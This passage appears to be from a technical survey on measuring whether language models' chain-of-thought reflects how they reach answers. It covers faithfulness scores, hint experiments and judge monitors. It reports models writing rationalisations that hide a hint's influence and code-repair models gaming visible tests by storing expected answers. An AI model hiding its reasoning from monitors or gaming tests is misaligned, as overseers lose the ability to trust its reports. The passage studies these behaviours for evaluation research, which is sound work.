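Mean entailment, computed with an NLI model, was no better than guessing. The number of unsupported steps did slightly better than chance, but the total number of steps did just as well. A longer chain has more steps that can lack support. When Angdembay and colleagues divided the number of unsupported steps by chain length, the result fell to about chance.

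Knowing that the answer was wrong beat every score except the judge's. The reason is visible in the labels for the full set:

| | Labelled faithful | Labelled unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 682 | 107 |
| Wrong answer | 281 | 233 |

Experts judged 45% of the chains with wrong answers unfaithful, compared with 14% of those with correct answers. Sorting chains by whether their answers are correct therefore shows how well a score could do on this benchmark merely by detecting mistakes. This is not a practical way to detect unfaithfulness, since a user who already had the right answer would have less need to check the chain.

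The connection may come partly from the labelling. Angdembay and colleagues think the annotators probably knew which answers were correct, and a wrong answer can make the steps before it look worse. Jacovi and Goldberg had similarly warned against using correct answers to evaluate faithfulness, because doing so brings in people's expectations of what the model should have done.

The size of the effect also depends on the version of the data. In the audited release, 69% of the unfaithful chains had wrong answers, but the counts in the original paper give 52%. Between those versions, the number of unfaithful chains with correct answers fell from 185 to 107. Until July 2026, the online documentation had the codes for correct and wrong answers swapped. Anyone who tests a score on such labels should state the version and check the codes against the data.

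A simple way to remove the influence of correctness is to analyse chains with correct answers separately from chains with wrong ones. Correctness then can't help distinguish the chains within a group, because it is the same for all of them.

| Predictor | AUROC among wrong answers | AUROC among correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of unsupported steps | 0.541 | 0.626 |
| Number of steps | 0.547 | 0.622 |
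| Step-removal score, used as intended | 0.470 | 0.333 |
| Prompted judge | 0.635 | 0.832 |

Among wrong answers, only the judge did detectably better than chance. This group had 270 chains, too few to rule out modest effects, so the other scores may still contain some information.

### Why the step-removal score pointed the wrong way

The step-removal score is the average change in the probability of the model's answer when one step is removed, so a high score is supposed to mean that the answer depends on the written steps. But among correct answers, chains that experts considered faithful averaged 0.23, compared with 0.41 for those they considered unfaithful.

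Angdembay and colleagues' explanation is that a model that can solve the problem works out the missing step and gives the same answer, but a model that has written a rationalisation for an answer it could not derive may be unable to work out that step.

In an example with invented probabilities, two models are asked how many nails there are in five boxes of twelve plus seven loose ones. The first model can do the sum. It gives the answer 67 a probability of 0.98 after its full chain and an average of 0.93 when a step is removed, so its step-removal score is 0.05. The second model cannot do the sum, so it guesses 67 and writes steps to fit. Its probability for 67 falls from 0.95 to an average of 0.55 when a step is removed, which gives a score of 0.40. The test therefore rates the rationalisation as much more faithful than the real solution.

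The explanation is plausible, but it does not cover every unfaithful chain. The nail model that recalls the answer doesn't need its steps either, so it would also get a low score. A low score may come from a capable model that used its chain or from one that ignored it. A high score, like a high TTS, does not rule out that the model guessed the answer before it wrote the text.

The inversion alone also does not show that step removal is a bad measure of causal fidelity, because the experts may have mislabelled some chains. Determining whether the score or the labels are wrong requires labels that do not depend on a reader's judgment.

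### Chains that follow a hint without mentioning it

Angdembay and colleagues made such labels by planting hints. They gave problems to Llama and Qwen without hints. When a model got one wrong, they asked again and added a hint such as "I think the answer is B, but I'm not sure", where B was the correct option. They kept the new chain if the model switched to the suggested answer without mentioning the hint. For comparison, they used chains from problems the model had solved without a hint, so both groups ended in correct answers.

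On one algebra problem, Llama answered E without the hint. When given a hint towards B, it wrote a fluent derivation of B that did not mention the hint. A reader who saw only the question and the derivation would have no obvious reason to suspect it.

Angdembay and colleagues then applied the step-removal score to the multiple-choice problems. Its AUROC was 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen, so the hinted chains again tended to get higher faithfulness scores. A different hint, that the answer key listed the option, gave almost the same results.

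This supports their explanation of the inversion but is weaker as an independent test of the score. The comparison chains came from problems that the models could solve alone, so one would expect them to recover from a deletion. A classifier that used only a model's internal representation of the question partly separated the groups, with AUROCs of 0.646 and 0.664. Problem difficulty therefore partly predicts the label before the model has written a step.

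The labels are also noisy because the models generate text with some randomness. On a second attempt without a hint, Llama solved 59% of the problems it had previously got wrong. Some of the chains labeled as following a hint may therefore be second attempts that would have succeeded without one.

Even when a hint changed the answer, the chain may have helped produce the new answer. The hint could have led the model to a better method, which it then carried out in writing. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), Zaman and Srivastava make the related argument that a chain can be faithful without mentioning a hint. A hint-based label shows that something outside the visible steps mattered, but it doesn't show what the steps contributed.

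Angdembay and colleagues report that Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026) found the same failure without relying on human labels. In *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, related tests reportedly had below-chance AUROCs on cases constructed so that the truth was known. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, describe those cases as correct answers given outright and responses that follow a wrong hint. If the finding holds up, annotator mistakes cannot fully explain the inversion. Sun cautions, however, that such constructed truths depend on particular tasks and may not generalise to other models and kinds of explanation.

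### What a judge's success is worth

The audit's judge, GPT-4o-mini, received the question, the options and the chain, but not the correct answer, and rated the chain's unfaithfulness from 0 to 100. According to its instructions, a model can reach a wrong answer faithfully and rationalise a correct one.

It scored an AUROC of 0.782 on the full set, compared with 0.703 for knowing only which answers were wrong. It also did well among the correct answers, where detecting mistakes could not help. Leaving out the 340 chains that GPT-4o-mini had written itself made little difference. These results are the best evidence in the audit that the text of a chain carries some signal about the labels.

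But the annotators had also judged from the text. The judge's instructions listed post-hoc rationalisation and steps that do not support the answer, which are close to the signs that the annotators used. The judge could agree with the annotators because both had detected how the model reached its answer, or because both had noticed the same weaknesses in the writing. The AUROC would be equally high either way. Angdembay and colleagues did not report the judge's performance on the hinted chains, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

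In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) tested a judge against labels obtained by intervention. They trained a one-billion-parameter model to rely on hints and ran it on each question with and without a hint. They counted a response as hint-reliant only if adding the hint changed the answer to the one the hint suggested. The judge, Qwen3-14B, had to identify these responses from the output of the hinted run alone.

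| Test questions | Judge | Trivial rule: suspect every answer that matches the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (SVAMP) | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Social common sense (SIQA) | 0.62 | 0.56 |

The arithmetic result shows that a judge can sometimes detect real influence from the text. In a related set of arithmetic problems, the final answer contradicted the last calculation in 79% of the hint-reliant responses and 4% of the others. In those hint-reliant responses, the model worked out one number and then gave the hinted one. Ordinary questions make it easier to write plausible support for any option. On a related set of common-sense questions, the chain failed to mention the chosen option in 26% of the hint-reliant responses and 7% of the others.

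To check that such mismatches mattered, Ferreira and colleagues replaced the chains in the hint-reliant common-sense responses with chains from random questions. This raised the AUROC of a text classifier they had trained for the task from 0.68 to 0.82. So incoherence can be good evidence that a model did not follow its chain, although a coherent chain does not show that it did. A larger model would probably write fewer open contradictions than this one, which had learned to write bare equations and then to depend on hints.

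Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, focused on chains that hide the influence of a hint. They gave three open models hints towards every option of multiple-choice questions and discarded the chains that mentioned a hint. The task was to identify which of the answers matching the hint the model would not have given without it.

The judge, GPT-5-nano, received the hinted question, the whole chain and the answer. It did about as well as a probe on the model's internal states from before the model wrote any of the chain. A probe on the states at the end of the chain did better than the judge, clearly for Qwen and Gemma and by a smaller margin for Llama.

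The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because they were trained on labelled examples and GPT-5-nano is a small model without that training. Still, much of the information needed to predict the hint's effect was available before the chain existed. A judge may likewise be estimating how tempting the hint is or how hard the question looks. To show that a judge detects unfaithfulness from the steps, researchers should also run it on the question, hint and answer without the chain, and count only the improvement over that result as evidence from the chain.

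### Choosing realistic cases

The easiest way to make an unfaithful chain is to ask a model for one. Angdembay and colleagues gave seven models the correct answers to math problems and told them to write convincing steps towards those answers. They then trained probes to distinguish these chains from real solutions. The probes worked to some degree in all seven models, with AUROCs of up to 0.81 on new examples.

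These probes did not generalise to the chains experts labelled. For Llama, their average AUROC on expert-labelled chains with wrong answers was 0.431, compared with 0.616 for probes trained on hinted chains. For Qwen, probes trained on hinted math problems did no better than chance. A detector that recognises rationalisations written on request may have learned how the request affects a model, which may have little to do with rationalisations that arise on their own.

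Leaving out problems the model originally answered incorrectly can also distort a test. Pan and Pan used arithmetic problems where a program could calculate the right answer after part of the reasoning was edited. They measured how often the model's answer changed as it should. In their main run, with GLM-5.3 on 1,000 problems, this rate was 7.4 percentage points higher among the problems the model had originally answered correctly than among all of them. The bias was in the same direction in all four systems they tested.

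The size of the gap follows from a short formula. Let A be 1 if the answer changes appropriately after the edit and 0 otherwise, and let C be 1 if the original answer was correct and 0 otherwise. Then

gap = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1).

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 problems correctly, and its answer changes appropriately on 60 of those 80 and on 5 of the other 20. The rate of appropriate change is 75% among the correct answers and 65% overall, a gap of 0.10. The covariance between correctness and appropriate change is 0.60 − 0.65 × 0.80 = 0.08, and dividing it by 0.80 gives the same gap. There is no gap if the model is always correct, or if correctness and appropriate change are unrelated.

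Zhai and colleagues, like Jia and Mu, used only chains with correct answers, so neither group's rates are estimates for all of a model's chains. Pan and Pan recommend including every chain where the correct response to an edit is available, and otherwise stating which chains the test left out.

A detector's verdicts can also change with the random seed, which sets the random choices in a run. In *SIFT*, Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on nearly 15,000 chains from eight models. All the existing detectors lost at least 0.15 in AUROC when the domain, model or language changed, but more than 80% of the instability in their verdicts came from changing the seed. Averaging four runs with different seeds removed most of the advantage of a more elaborate detector that Mohammad and colleagues had designed for stability. Anyone validating a fidelity test should therefore repeat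 it with several seeds before interpreting a small difference between models.

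## Building a score that responds to causal fidelity

A score that responds to causal fidelity has to measure how the generator's answer depends on the steps it wrote. The failures described so far suggest six requirements.

| Requirement | Failure it prevents | How to attempt it |
|---|---|---|
| Run the generator again | Two models that wrote the same text get the same score | Collect new answers after each change |
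| Change what a step states, and separately reword it | A reaction to wording, or plain chance, looks like use of the step | Compare the two rates of changed answers |
| Separate the chain's effect from the question's direct effect | A recalled answer looks like a derived one | Replace the chain and the question one at a time |
| Allow for redundancy and self-repair | A step looks useless because the model could restore it | Change repeated statements together, or alter the model itself |
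| Use text the model might have written | The score measures confusion | Take replacement steps from the generator's own output |
| Test each link | One influential step hides several decorative ones | Change one statement and check which others change |

Rerunning the generator is not enough to make a score respond to causal fidelity. The step-removal score reruns it but still rated suspicious chains as more faithful than sound ones.

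### Changing what a step states

Any edit to a step's meaning also changes its wording, and either could change the answer. A second edit that keeps the meaning helps to separate the two:

content effect = answers changed by a content edit − answers changed by a rewording

Suppose that changing "60 + 7 = 67" to "60 + 7 = 65" changes the answer in 62% of runs, and that rewording it as "adding 7 to 60 gives 67" changes the answer in 12%. The content effect is the difference, 50 percentage points. If the rewording had changed the answer in 58% of runs, the effect would be only 4 points, and the model would seem to be reacting to almost any edit.

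A model's output can change even when its input is not edited. In *Interventional Grounding Audits*, Nakamura (2026) gave GPT-4o 50 artificial logic problems, changed one premise at a time and checked which written steps changed. In 39 cases, a step changed although the correct proof did not connect it to the edited premise. Nakamura attributed 36 of these to random variation in the output, even though the temperature setting, which controls randomness, was zero. Such a test therefore also needs several runs of the unedited input.

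Nakamura calls a step "grounded" in a premise if changing the premise's content changes the step but rewording the premise does not. If both change it, the step is "input-sensitive", which is not evidence that the step depends logically on the premise. The rewording control made almost no difference in this experiment because a program had already reduced each conclusion to a standard form. It should matter more for ordinary prose, which has no standard form.

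### The effect through the chain and the direct effect

A content effect shows that the model responded to a step, but the question may still have supplied much of the answer. In their work on CASE, Wang and colleagues used two measures from earlier research to estimate these influences:

- The controlled indirect effect is the share of answers that change when the question stays the same and a chain arguing for a different answer replaces the original.
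- The controlled direct effect is the share that change when the chain stays the same and a different question replaces the original.

A faithful model should have a high indirect effect and a low direct effect. For the nail question, the new chain could conclude that the nail is wooden, and the new question could be about a rubber band. The deriving model might change 95% of its answers when given the new chain and 20% when given the new question, while the recalling model might change 5% and 95%.

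The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B before and after applying CASE, which consists of training and masking. ARC-Easy is the easier part of ARC, and StrategyQA contains true-or-false questions about general knowledge.

| | Changed by a new chain | Changed by a new question | Changed by dots in place of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, before | 96.2% | 35.8% | 4.2% |
| ARC-Easy, after | 97.6% | 0.2% | 63.6% |
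| StrategyQA, before | 61.2% | 38.2% | 70.8% |
| StrategyQA, after | 83.4% | 48.0% | 93.0% |

Before CASE, Llama nearly always chose another option on ARC-Easy when given a chain that argued for it, yet its answer hardly ever depended on its own chain. A high indirect effect therefore shows that a chain *can* control the answer, but not that the original chain produced it.

Part of the rise in the last column comes from CASE's design, which hides the question from the answer tokens. When dots replace the chain, the model has little information left to answer from. A model choosing at random among four options would change its answer about 75% of the time.

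On StrategyQA, the direct effect increased, which is worse, for two of the three models tested, including Llama. Wang and colleagues also combined four measures into one overall score, which rose from 0.543 to 0.723 for Llama on the same dataset. Anyone who saw only the overall score would miss the increase in the direct effect.

The direct measure can also wrongly count a careful answer as a shortcut. If the question is about a rubber band and the chain is about a nail, a model may detect the mismatch and answer the question instead of following the chain. A smaller change to the question, such as adding a misleading remark about the answer, avoids this problem because the original chain is still relevant.

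Another result from CASE shows why unedited reruns matter here too. In one variant, CASE deleted the question and had the model answer from the chain alone. Replacing the question should then have no effect, but the direct measure on ARC-Easy was still 20.2%. Something else must have changed those answers, perhaps random sampling or different answer options.

### Hints that act through the chain

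A related pair of measures can show how a hint reaches the answer. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava collected two chains for each question, one written without a hint and one written with it. They then mixed the questions and chains:

natural direct effect = p(hinted answer | question with hint, original chain) − p(hinted answer | original question, original chain)

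natural indirect effect = p(hinted answer | original question, chain written with hint) − p(hinted answer | original question, original chain)

Suppose a model gives "the nail does not conduct" a probability of 0.05. Adding a professor's opinion to the question as a hint, while keeping the old chain, raises the probability to 0.20. Leaving out the hint but using the chain the model wrote with it raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.45. The direct effect is 0.15 and the indirect effect is 0.40, so most of the hint's influence passes through the chain. The two effects need not add up to the total effect, because a hint and a chain can reinforce each other.

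Zaman and Srivastava applied this to chains that did not mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three datasets. When the hint was metadata that gave away the answer, the direct effect was generally larger. They conclude that a hint can still act through a chain that does not mention it, so the omission does not prove that the chain was a rationalisation.

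The argument is sound, but the indirect effect may overstate how much the reasoning contributed. A chain written under a hint can end by naming the hinted option, and the model may just copy it. To help rule this out, sentences that state the answer could be removed before the swap. The language model that checked for mentions of the hint also caught only 31% of them, so some of the "unmentioned" hints probably did appear in the text.

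For one larger reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, the indirect effect of the metadata hint was negative, meaning that the chain written with the hint made the hinted answer less likely. Taking absolute values would hide this, so the score should be reported with its sign.

### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, wanted measures that would work on any task without a specially designed hint or edit. They divided faithfulness into three properties. With *z* for the question, *x* for the chain and *y* for the answer:

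- A chain is sufficient if H(y | x) is low, meaning that little uncertainty about the answer remains once the chain is known.
- It is complete if I(z; y | x) is close to zero, meaning that the question adds almost no information about the answer once the chain is known.
- It is necessary if changing the chain changes the answer.

A chain can have any one of these properties without the others. For example, the chain is sufficient in both nail models but necessary only in the deriving model.

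Jia and colleagues estimate sufficiency with an outside model, to avoid having the generator assess its own chain. That makes it a text-only score, which must be the same for both nail models. The other two properties have two estimates each:

| Property | Estimate from masking | Estimate from gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | How far the answer probabilities move when the answer tokens cannot attend to the question (lower is better) | The question's share of the answer's total sensitivity (lower is better) |
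| Necessity | How far they move when the answer tokens cannot attend to the chain (higher is better) | The chain's share of that sensitivity (higher is better) |

The masking estimates use KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The gradient estimates measure how much a tiny change to each token's internal representation would affect the answer.

To validate the measures, Jia and colleagues compared two models on difficult science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Four language-model judges found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases, compared with 54.3% for a distilled DeepSeek model. Qwen also scored higher on sufficiency and both gradient estimates. The DeepSeek model scored higher on the masking estimate of necessity, which Jia and colleagues consider unreliable as a guide to faithfulness on its own.

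They also found that the masking estimate of completeness is unreliable when a model is nearly certain of its answer. In a hypothetical example, one model is 99% sure the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes", another is 60% sure, and hiding the question leaves both at 50%. The KL divergence is 0.92 bits for the first model and only 0.03 bits for the second. The more confident model's value is about thirty times as high, even though hiding the question removed each model's whole preference.

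Jia and colleagues therefore rely mainly on the gradient estimates, but the evidence for them is weak. The comparison involved only two models, so an uninformative measure would have had a 50% chance of ranking them correctly. The judges also looked for acknowledgement of a hint, which Zaman and Srivastava argue is a poor substitute for faithfulness.

The gradient estimate of necessity also depends on chain length, because it adds up sensitivity over all the tokens in the chain. If every token mattered equally, a 100-token chain after a 100-token question would get about 0.5 of the total sensitivity, and a 900-token chain after the same question would get about 0.9. Anyone using the estimate should report the chain's share of the tokens alongside its share of the sensitivity.

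### Redundancy and self-repair

Deleting a step often has no effect because the model can work it out again from the question or copy it from elsewhere in the chain. Replacing the step's content everywhere it appears partly solves this problem and requires no access to the model's internals. For example, if the claim that the nail is metal appears in two steps, both should be changed to "the nail is made of plastic". The model may still recover the original claim from the question, so a small effect remains ambiguous.

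The unlearning test by Tutek and colleagues avoids this problem by making the model forget a step before it answers without a chain. They trained for five rounds per step and targeted only content words, because earlier attempts had damaged the model's ability to write out reasoning. They also trained only one part of each layer, which earlier research had linked to stored facts.

A hard score counts a chain as faithful if the model changes its answer after forgetting any one of the steps. A soft score measures how much forgetting a given step lowers the probability of the original answer.

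Three checks accompany the scores: how much the step's probability fell, whether answers to other questions stayed the same, and whether the model kept its general knowledge. For LLaMA-3-8B on harder school science questions, the probability of the targeted step fell by 43.2% on average, while accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell only from 63.9% to 63.8%.

| Model and questions | Answers changed by forgetting a step | Answers changed by a planted mistake |
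|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B, ARC-Challenge | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, StrategyQA | 30.7% | 32.3% |
| Phi-3, ARC-Challenge | 39.1% | 27.6% |
| Phi-3, StrategyQA | 22.2% | 49.7% |

Unlearning generally identified more chains as faithful than planted mistakes did, though not on every dataset. Part of the difference may come from the counting rule, since a chain with many steps has many chances to pass.

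Tutek and colleagues describe the hard score as a lower bound, because the model may be able to reach its answer another way or the unlearning may have failed to remove the relevant knowledge. A changed answer is therefore more informative than an unchanged one.

People rated how well a step supported the answer in 100 examples, using a scale from 1 to 5. The correlation between their ratings and the soft score was only 0.15, and it rose to 0.27 after the team excluded steps whose removal had made the original answer more likely.

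Another way to intervene inside the model is to remove parts of its internal state. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind CASE, does this with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks an internal state down into a small number of active features, many of which match recognisable concepts. The team ran each model once with only the question and once with the question and its chain, then found the features that were active in both runs when the model answered. They removed these shared features from the run without a chain and measured how far the answer's probability fell.

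Removing the shared features had a large effect, while removing the same number of randomly chosen other features had almost none. But the amount of overlap between the two runs' internal features poorly predicted the size of the effect. Among examples with above-median overlap, 54% also had an above-median effect, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The results also depended on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect differed by up to 0.3 between neighbouring layers. Researchers who report a single layer should explain how they chose it.

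Like unlearning, this method does not measure causal fidelity directly, because the recalling nail model may use the same features whether or not a chain is present. Both teams also kept only questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without its chain. This makes the comparison cleaner but excludes the questions where writing the chain changed the answer.

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) assumes that after reading the earlier steps, a model has already predicted the next one and partly anticipated those that follow. The method makes targeted changes to the model's parameters to disturb the computation behind one step, then measures how much the model's confidence in the answer changes. This could detect a step that the model computed before writing it down, so a high score does not show that the written words mattered.

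Changes to the text and changes to the model complement each other. If planting a mistake in a step doesn't affect the answer but unlearning the knowledge in that step does, the model probably uses the knowledge without relying on the written step.

### Keeping the inputs plausible

An unusual input, such as a row of dots or a chain about a different object from the one in the question, can change a model's answer just because the model has never seen anything like it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* raises the same concern about forcing a model to write longer chains than it normally would.

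CASE compares two ways to remove the question's direct influence. Deleting the question leaves the model with a chain but not the context that prompted it, while masking keeps the internal states the model formed when reading the question. On ARC-Easy, masking gave slightly higher accuracy (94.4% against 93.8%) and a much lower direct effect. Masking is also artificial, however, because models do not normally answer with part of their input hidden.

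The safest way to get a replacement step is to sample many continuations from the generator, starting just before the original step, and pick one that states something different. This works well for arithmetic, where a model often makes several different errors, but badly for the nail example, because a competent model given that the nail is iron will not write that it is plastic.

In that case, the tester can first change the fact in the question. Given a question about a plastic nail, the generator will write its own step about a plastic nail, which the tester can copy into the original chain. The copied step is in the model's own style but still conflicts with the original facts. The tester can also usefully record how probable the edited step is under the generator compared with the original, because large effects that occur only with very improbable edits may reflect confusion.

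### Testing each link of a tree

A single score for a whole chain cannot show which steps the model used. An entailment tree allows a more precise test because it specifies which statements should follow from which. If someone changes one statement, everything above it that depends on it should change, and nothing else should.

For ordinary prose, someone first has to draw the tree or graph. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs a language model to list the facts and earlier steps that each step uses directly, give each link a confidence from 0 to 1, and leave out any link below 0.3. The resulting graph shows the links that the text appears to describe. Testing whether the generator follows those links requires interventions.

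In the nail tree, facts 1 and 2 each link to the intermediate conclusion, and that conclusion and fact 3 each link to the answer. For the test, the question also states that plastics do not conduct electricity and allows the answer "cannot tell". The percentages below are invented. They show how often the intermediate conclusion changed and how often the answer changed to the one named in the second column. Where no change was expected, they show how often the answer changed at all.

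| Change | What logic predicts | Deriving model: conclusion / answer | Recalling model: conclusion / answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact 1 becomes "the nail is made of plastic" | Both change, answer "no" | 95% / 92% | 90% / 6% |
| Fact 2 becomes "iron is not a metal" | Both change, answer "cannot tell" | 80% / 74% | 72% / 3% |
| Fact 3 becomes "metals do not conduct electricity" | Only the answer changes, to "no" | 2% / 90% | 2% / 4% |
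| The intermediate conclusion becomes "the nail is made of plastic" | The answer changes to "no" | set by the tester / 70% | set by the tester / 5% |
| Fact 1 becomes plastic, but the original conclusion stays in place | The answer stays "yes" | held fixed / 15% | held fixed / 5% |
| Fact 1 is reworded | Nothing changes | 1% / 2% | 1% / 1% |

A link's strength is the rate of predicted changes minus the rate after rewording. For the deriving model, the strength of the link from the intermediate conclusion to the answer is 70 − 2 = 68 points, and its other three links have strengths of 94, 79 and 88 points. For the recalling model, the two links into the intermediate conclusion are also strong, at 89 and 71 points, but the two links into the answer have strengths of only 3 and 4 points.

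The recalling model therefore uses the facts when it writes its steps, but its answer does not depend on those steps. An overall score would not have shown where the failure occurs. The failure also becomes visible in the text when the facts change, because the model writes that the nail is plastic and still answers "yes".

Predicting how the answer should change matters as much as detecting that it changed, because a test that accepted any changed answer would give credit for a random one. For example, if a reasoning chain answers "yes" because iron is a metal, denying that premise removes the support for "yes" but does not prove "no", so the correct answer becomes "cannot tell".

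The fifth row tests whether fact 1 affects the answer other than through the intermediate conclusion. An answer that depends only on that conclusion and fact 3 should not change when fact 1 does. The deriving model still changes 15% of its answers, perhaps because the altered fact conflicts with the conclusion. The recalling model's figure is low because its answers hardly respond to any change, so it doesn't count as a success.

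The test is practical for small trees. Testing four links, with 20 runs of a content edit and 20 runs of a rewording for each, takes 160 runs. However, a rate near 50% estimated from only 20 runs has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points either way. Long chains would need either many more runs or a random sample of links.

### How close existing tests come

Nakamura's audit is the closest published version of this test. It uses problems from ProntoQA, a set of artificial proofs about invented categories, with statements such as "every wumpus is a tumpus". Nakamura replaced one category name with a new invented word, had GPT-4o solve the problem again and compared the new steps with the originals.

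The method recovered the links in the correct proofs with an F1 of 0.806. Comparing the raw text of the steps, without standardising them, did almost as well at 0.787. These figures measure agreement with the correct proof, because nobody knows which links GPT-4o actually used. If GPT-4o had skipped a premise, a test that correctly detected this would score lower.

Nakamura also reports "right answer, wrong reasoning" in 66% of the problems, but this figure is not good evidence of wrong reasoning. A problem was counted if at least one step did not change when a premise the proof needs was edited. In all of these cases, the premise was one like "Alex is a wumpus", and the edit replaced "wumpus" throughout the problem. Alex still belongs to the renamed category, and every member of that category is still a tumpus, so the conclusion "Alex is a tumpus" is still correct and the step should not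 have changed. Nakamura acknowledges this limitation of the edit.

Changing the name in only one premise breaks the chain of inferences and exposes these links. It also changes every later step, so many indirect links look direct. Nakamura filtered out the indirect links by discounting a change if the previous step had also changed, which raised F1 to 0.819. This filter works for proofs that form a single line. In a branching tree, the tester would instead have to hold the intermediate conclusions fixed, as in the fifth row of the nail table.

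Nakamura changed premises in the question, so the audit shows how facts affect the written steps but not whether the steps affect the answer. Invented categories such as "wumpus" are good for checking that a test works, but they can't be used to detect when a model answers from recall, because it has nothing to recall about them. Real questions with altered facts, such as a plastic nail, are better for detecting recall.

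The sentence-removal experiment by Levy and colleagues tests for links between sentences in ordinary prose. To avoid borderline cases, they counted a link only if a language model rated the similarity of the original and rewritten sentences at 2 or lower, and ruled one out only if the rating was 8 or higher. They did not test the sentence immediately before the rewritten one, where a direct link is often most likely.

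*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) changes one step and measures how far the model's predictions shift at each later step. This gives a full table of influences without anyone having to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. However, the published graphs keep only the strongest link leaving each step, so a fact that supports two conclusions would appear to support only one. A link test should therefore use the full table.

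### Training on a fidelity measure

If the fidelity measures captured a single property, training a model on one should improve its scores on the others. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, using three open models and two sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question, they sampled several chains and scored them on one measure. They then trained the model either to imitate the best chain or to prefer it to the worst one.

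The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on a set of science questions after the second kind of training. Each value is the average drop in the probability of the original answer after the edit. Higher values are better, except for paraphrasing, where zero is best.

| Trained on | Truncation | Mistake | Filler | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.121 | 0.097 | 0.155 | −0.022 |
| Truncation | 0.148 | 0.122 | 0.154 | −0.004 |
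| Mistake | 0.119 | 0.191 | 0.163 | −0.038 |
| Filler | 0.167 | 0.138 | 0.179 | −0.011 |
| Paraphrase | 0.150 | 0.097 | 0.175 | −0.012 |

Training on mistakes nearly doubled the mistake score, but it slightly lowered the truncation score and moved the paraphrase score further from zero. Across all models and both kinds of training, the paraphrase score got worse in 8 of 12 cases after training on mistakes. A model may learn to react to any change in its chain, including changes that should not matter. This is another reason to report a rewording control with every content effect.

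Training on one of these four measures improved another in 45 of 72 cases on one dataset and 51 of 72 on the other, compared with 36 expected by chance. The measures are related, but not closely enough for any one of them to replace the others.

Sun and colleagues also found that training on the unlearning score improved the measures based on text or input words in 47 of 55 cases, and that training on the text-based measures improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48. They conclude that the unlearning score is the more reliable target. Because the two success rates are nearly the same (85% and 83%), this conclusion depends on the size of the gains. Training on the text-based measures raised the unlearning score by about 21% to 83% as much as training on it directly did. The largest of these gains was only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

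The examples they inspected suggest that many shared gains came from chains that no longer contradicted their answers. Before training, one model chose "a spa trip" as a good way to improve health while arguing that it might not. After training, its chain supported the choice. This better agreement is welcome, but a text-only score could have detected it too.

Jia and colleagues instead left the reward unchanged. In one version of their method, only the chain's tokens could directly shape the model's parameters during reinforcement learning. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on mathematics without hints, then tested it with wrong hints. It followed them about as often as a model with ordinary training, but when it did, its chain reflected the hint at least implicitly in about 90% of cases. The ordinary model's chains disclosed hints less as training went on.

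The results were similar for models trained to repair code. The models learned to pass the visible tests by storing the expected answers in a table. None of the four methods prevented this, but three made the trick much more likely to appear in the chain. Training can therefore make a chain more informative about bad behaviour without reducing the behaviour.

A fidelity measure stops being an independent check once a developer trains on it. Developers should keep at least one measure out of training, preferably one that works differently from the one they train on. For example, if training used a measure based on editing the chain's text, the held-out measure could use unlearning.

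### Reporting the result

Validity and fidelity should be separate figures. If a chain scores 0.94 for validity and 0.04 for fidelity, the average is 0.49, which describes neither property and could equally come from a mediocre chain that the model partly used. Sun also treats an explanation's plausibility, usefulness and faithfulness as separate dimensions of quality.

The report should give the generator's version, the prompt, the sampling settings and the number of runs and random seeds. It should state which chains the test left out, particularly any that led to wrong answers or were for questions the model could answer without a chain. It should also disclose whether anyone trained the generator on the validity score or the fidelity measure.

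The template below uses invented results for the two nail models. "Known cases" are chains whose causal role the tester has established by another method, and "coverage" is the share of edited runs that gave a readable answer.

| Figure to report | Deriving model | Recalling model |
|---|---|---|
| **Validity** | | |
| Entailment score of the weakest step, with the NLI model named | 0.94 | 0.94 |
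| **Fidelity: share of answers that changed** | | |
| No edit | 1% | 1% |
| One fact reworded | 2% | 1% |
| Intermediate conclusion changed in content | 70% | 5% |
| Whole chain replaced, same question | 95% | 5% |
| Question replaced, same chain | 20% | 95% |
| **Fidelity: links** | | |
| Weakest link, after subtracting the rewording rate | 68 points | 3 points |
| **Reliability of the fidelity test** | | |
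| AUROC on known cases for this generator | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Coverage | 96% | 94% |
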